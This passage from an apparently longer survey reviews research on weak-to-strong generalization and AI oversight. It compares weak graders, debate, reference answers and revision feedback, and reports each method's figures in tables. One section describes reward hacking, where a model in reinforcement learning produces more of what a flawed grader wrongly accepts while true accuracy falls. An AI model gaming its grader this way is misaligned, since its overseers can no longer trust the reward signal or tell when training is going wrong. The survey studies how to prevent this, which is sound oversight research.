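Burns and colleagues expected the labels to bring out what the student already knew. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether the weak grader also contributes its own knowledge. They paired four weak models of one to three billion parameters with three strong models of seven to nine billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the same language tasks.

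| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak grader | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the weak grader's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The researchers then looked at the test questions on which the grader and the student trained on true labels disagreed. Where the grader was wrong and that student was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. Where the grader was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge it gained from the grader. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, because these tasks have two possible answers and any model that disagrees with a wrong answer will be right.

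Students also gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the grader's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between student and grader. Similarity here means agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, much like kappa. Goel and colleagues compared 130 published models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

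If this pattern holds for assisted grading, the source of the background affects what the student learns as well as how well the grader grades. An accounting standard can give the grader a rule that the student lacks. An explanation written by the student tends to make the grader's mistakes more like the student's, which leaves less for the student to learn. Goel and colleagues did not test background material, and they note that a correlation does not show what causes the gains.

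### Training on assisted labels

Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, use SEAM to label data after it was given comparisons from their strong model, Qwen2-7B. They then trained the strong model on those labels. The results are averages over the six datasets of paired chatbot replies.

| Who or what produced the labels | Correct labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 56.0% |
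| Strong model alone | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Weak model after a debate | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Weak model with SEAM, all pairs | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Weak model with SEAM, half of the pairs | 66.3% | 60.1% |
| People (the true labels) | 100% | 67.8% |

Better labels generally trained better students, but the students improved much less than the labels did. SEAM with half of the pairs made the labels nearly 12 points more accurate than the weak model's own, but improved the student by only four points. That student was also less than two points better than one trained on the strong model's own labels, which require no weak grader.

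Discarding half of the pairs raised label accuracy by 5.6 points but student accuracy by only 0.7. SEAM keeps the pairs that the strong model judged most confidently, and the strong model probably learns the least from those. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where simply filtering out incorrect labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

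On CaiHarmless, a dataset about harmless replies, the share of correct labels rose from 53.6% to 68.2%, but the student's accuracy stayed at about 52%. A student trained on true labels reached 91.9%, so the task was learnable. The remaining label errors may have been consistent, or the pairs that SEAM kept may have been too easy. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation. On another harmlessness dataset, SEAM raised the student's accuracy from 38.7% to 50.2%, a large gain that only brought it up to chance.

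Li and colleagues also used the students' preferences to train chatbots. When the preferences came from the SEAM student, GPT-4 preferred the new chatbot's replies to the original's on 73.5% of prompts. The figure was 32.8% for the student of the unaided weak model and 72.7% for the student trained on true labels. SEAM looks much better here than in the table of accuracies, but GPT-4 was the only judge, and its verdicts did not distinguish a student with 60% accuracy from one with 68%.

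In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained students on labels from graders that had read debates. (An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), used debates to label science questions in much the same way.) The debaters were copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter grader on the debates and the true answers, so it could learn how much to trust the arguments. The grader then labelled new questions, and they trained the student, also the 14-billion-parameter model, on those labels. The table gives the student's accuracy on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA) and preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH).

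| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| One grader with a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four graders, same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four graders, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

Lang and colleagues report that the performance gap recovered (PGR) on SciQ rose from 44% to 76%. That is a gain of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy, because the unaided grader already scored 90.0% and the ceiling, set by a student trained on true labels, was 93.4%. On AnthropicHH they report a PGR of 70%, although even the student trained on true labels did no better than chance.

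Having the grader read one debate improved the student by at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from averaging the labels of four graders that had each read a different debate. Four graders that shared one debate did barely better than a single grader. We would expect this if each debate leads its grader into somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average. This suggests that developers should give graders several independently written pieces of background instead of the same page for every label.

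Debate made the labels worse in Li and colleagues' experiment but slightly better in Lang and colleagues' experiment. Lang and colleagues' grader was larger and had been trained on debates with known answers, which may explain the difference.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes a different arrangement, in which models of seven and eight billion parameters graded their own answers. The much stronger DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. The training had these steps:

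1. Train the model directly on the reference answers.
2. Have it write five new answers to each instruction.
3. Have it compare all ten pairs of these answers, with the reference in its prompt, to find the best and the worst.
4. Train it to prefer the best answer to the worst.

A control model went through the same steps but was not given the reference when comparing answers. The table gives scores on two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a strong model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

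| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these steps | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Reference answers only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| All steps, no reference when grading | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| All steps, reference when grading | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Letting the grader see the reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The final models did about as well as models trained with a specialised reward model, which required separate preference data. The improvement was especially clear on coding and mathematics. References from the weaker GPT-4o mini still produced gains of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The large difference between these two gains suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on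 how researchers measure it.

### Using the student's own labels

Another way to deal with a poorly informed grader is to use fewer of its labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. Learning to make these estimates requires true answers, but they can come from a different set of questions.

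Compared with ordinary training on weak labels, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 83.3% with GPT-2 as the grader, and from 88.1% to 90.6% with a better grader of 1.8 billion parameters. On BoolQ and CosmosQA, the gains were about 2.5 to 3 points. Compared with the best alternative in each case, such as Burns and colleagues' formula, the gains were between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Choosing which labels to use improved accuracy more than adjusting them did.

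This method cannot correct a student that is confidently wrong. A student that confidently gives the balance-sheet answer to the lease question will train on its own mistake instead of the grader's label, even if the grader has read the exemption. The estimates might be more useful for deciding where to spend money on background. A developer could give the grader full source documents for the questions on which the student is unsure, and check a random sample of the rest.

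### When the student adapts to the grader

In all of these experiments, the labels were fixed before the student trained on them. In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers throughout training and the grader scores them. This makes consistent mistakes more dangerous, because the student is rewarded for producing more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

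In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the grader. The grader could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. When it saw only the student's solutions, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell.

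In another version, a copy of the student wrote a short critique of each solution for the grader to read alongside it. The copy earned a higher reward when the grader rejected the solution. The grader's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the student's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without critiques and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Kenton and colleagues report that this recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the student trained without critiques, not from the weak grader, so their figure is not comparable with the PGRs above. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

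The critiques could also mislead the grader. In early runs without a word limit, they kept getting longer, and the grader sided with the critic on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain.

For this kind of training, the type of error the grader makes may matter as well as the number of errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false accepts are worse than false rejects, because false accepts teach the student that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejects only withhold a reward. In their tests on programming and logic puzzles, adding a critic reduced the rate of false accepts by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings and left false rejects roughly unchanged. They did not train students on the labels. Their argument seems right for scattered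 false rejects but not for consistent ones. If a faulty answer key makes the grader reject the correct answer of $7,875 every time, the student will learn to avoid the correct treatment.

### Does the student learn the subject or only the verdicts?

In SEAM, the student trains only on the question, the two replies, a list of general principles and the verdict, not on the strong model's comparison. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the student writes its solution before the critique exists. In both cases, what the grader learned from the extra material reaches the student only through the grader's verdicts.

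A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. The label "correct" next to $7,875 does not include the rule exempting low-value assets. If the student has already learned that rule in earlier training, the label can train it to apply the rule. If not, it may still learn something close to the rule from many verdicts in which phones and laptops qualify and cars do not. But it can't infer one median solar-cell efficiency from the verdict on another, so it can only memorise the answers to questions like those.

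The students in Goel and colleagues' study did better than they could have by only imitating the grader, and they seem to have picked up some of its knowledge. But they fell back on their earlier beliefs more often on new questions than on the ones they had trained on, which suggests that they had also partly learned the verdicts themselves.

Training the student directly on the material may be a better way to teach it the subject. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, training Llama 3 8B on the reference answers raised its AlpacaEval score by 28.9 points, while letting the model see those answers again when it acted as grader added 5.6. These scores partly reflect style, so they are weak evidence about knowledge. A more direct test would be to train a student on verdicts about phones and laptops, then ask it about a cheap printer and have it explain the rule.

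### Revising an answer instead of training

A developer can also use a grader's complaints without training, by sending them back to the model for revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using programs to score the results: following instructions with checkable requirements such as length or format, answering factual questions, and solving arithmetic problems. An uninformed grader received only the response on the instruction and arithmetic tasks, and on the factual task it received the question and answer but not the source. These are the shares of requirements met or answers correct.

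| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from an uninformed grader | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from an informed grader | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only the request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A perfectly accurate report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

After feedback from the uninformed grader, the models did worse than at the start on instructions and factual questions. The drop in arithmetic was within the margin of error. On factual questions, simply asking for a revision did about as much harm, so the grader's complaints may not have caused the drop. In arithmetic, simply asking for a revision gave by far the worst results. A finished solution gives the model nothing new to check, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the request pushed it to change correct answers.

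The harm from uninformed complaints is clearest in how well responses follow instructions. Models asked only to revise fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. When given the uninformed grader's complaints, they fixed 90 and broke 331. For 185 of the 331, the grader had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of changes the models made for other reasons. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

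A grader that has seen none of the instructions is an extreme case. When Kumar and colleagues showed the grader the user's request without the detailed requirements, as if those were in a separate company policy, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. When they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, uninformed complaints again lowered scores on all three tasks, and informed complaints raised them by 6 to 16 points. So the benefit of background depended on the grader, but uninformed feedback lowered scores with both.

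These results don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the same verdicts. In revision, a wrong complaint directly affects one answer, with no other labels to offset it. Training combines thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes can cancel out. But a consistent mistake in the training labels can affect every later answer on the subject, whereas a bad revision leaves the model unchanged.

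Revision also allows precautions that training does not, because a developer still has the original answer and can keep it unless the revision passes a separate check. When Kumar and colleagues had models act only on the uninformed grader's most serious complaint, the loss on instructions shrank from 10 points to 4. Showing the grader a random 63% of the requirements turned the loss into a gain of 4 points, nearly the 5 points gained from showing it all of them.
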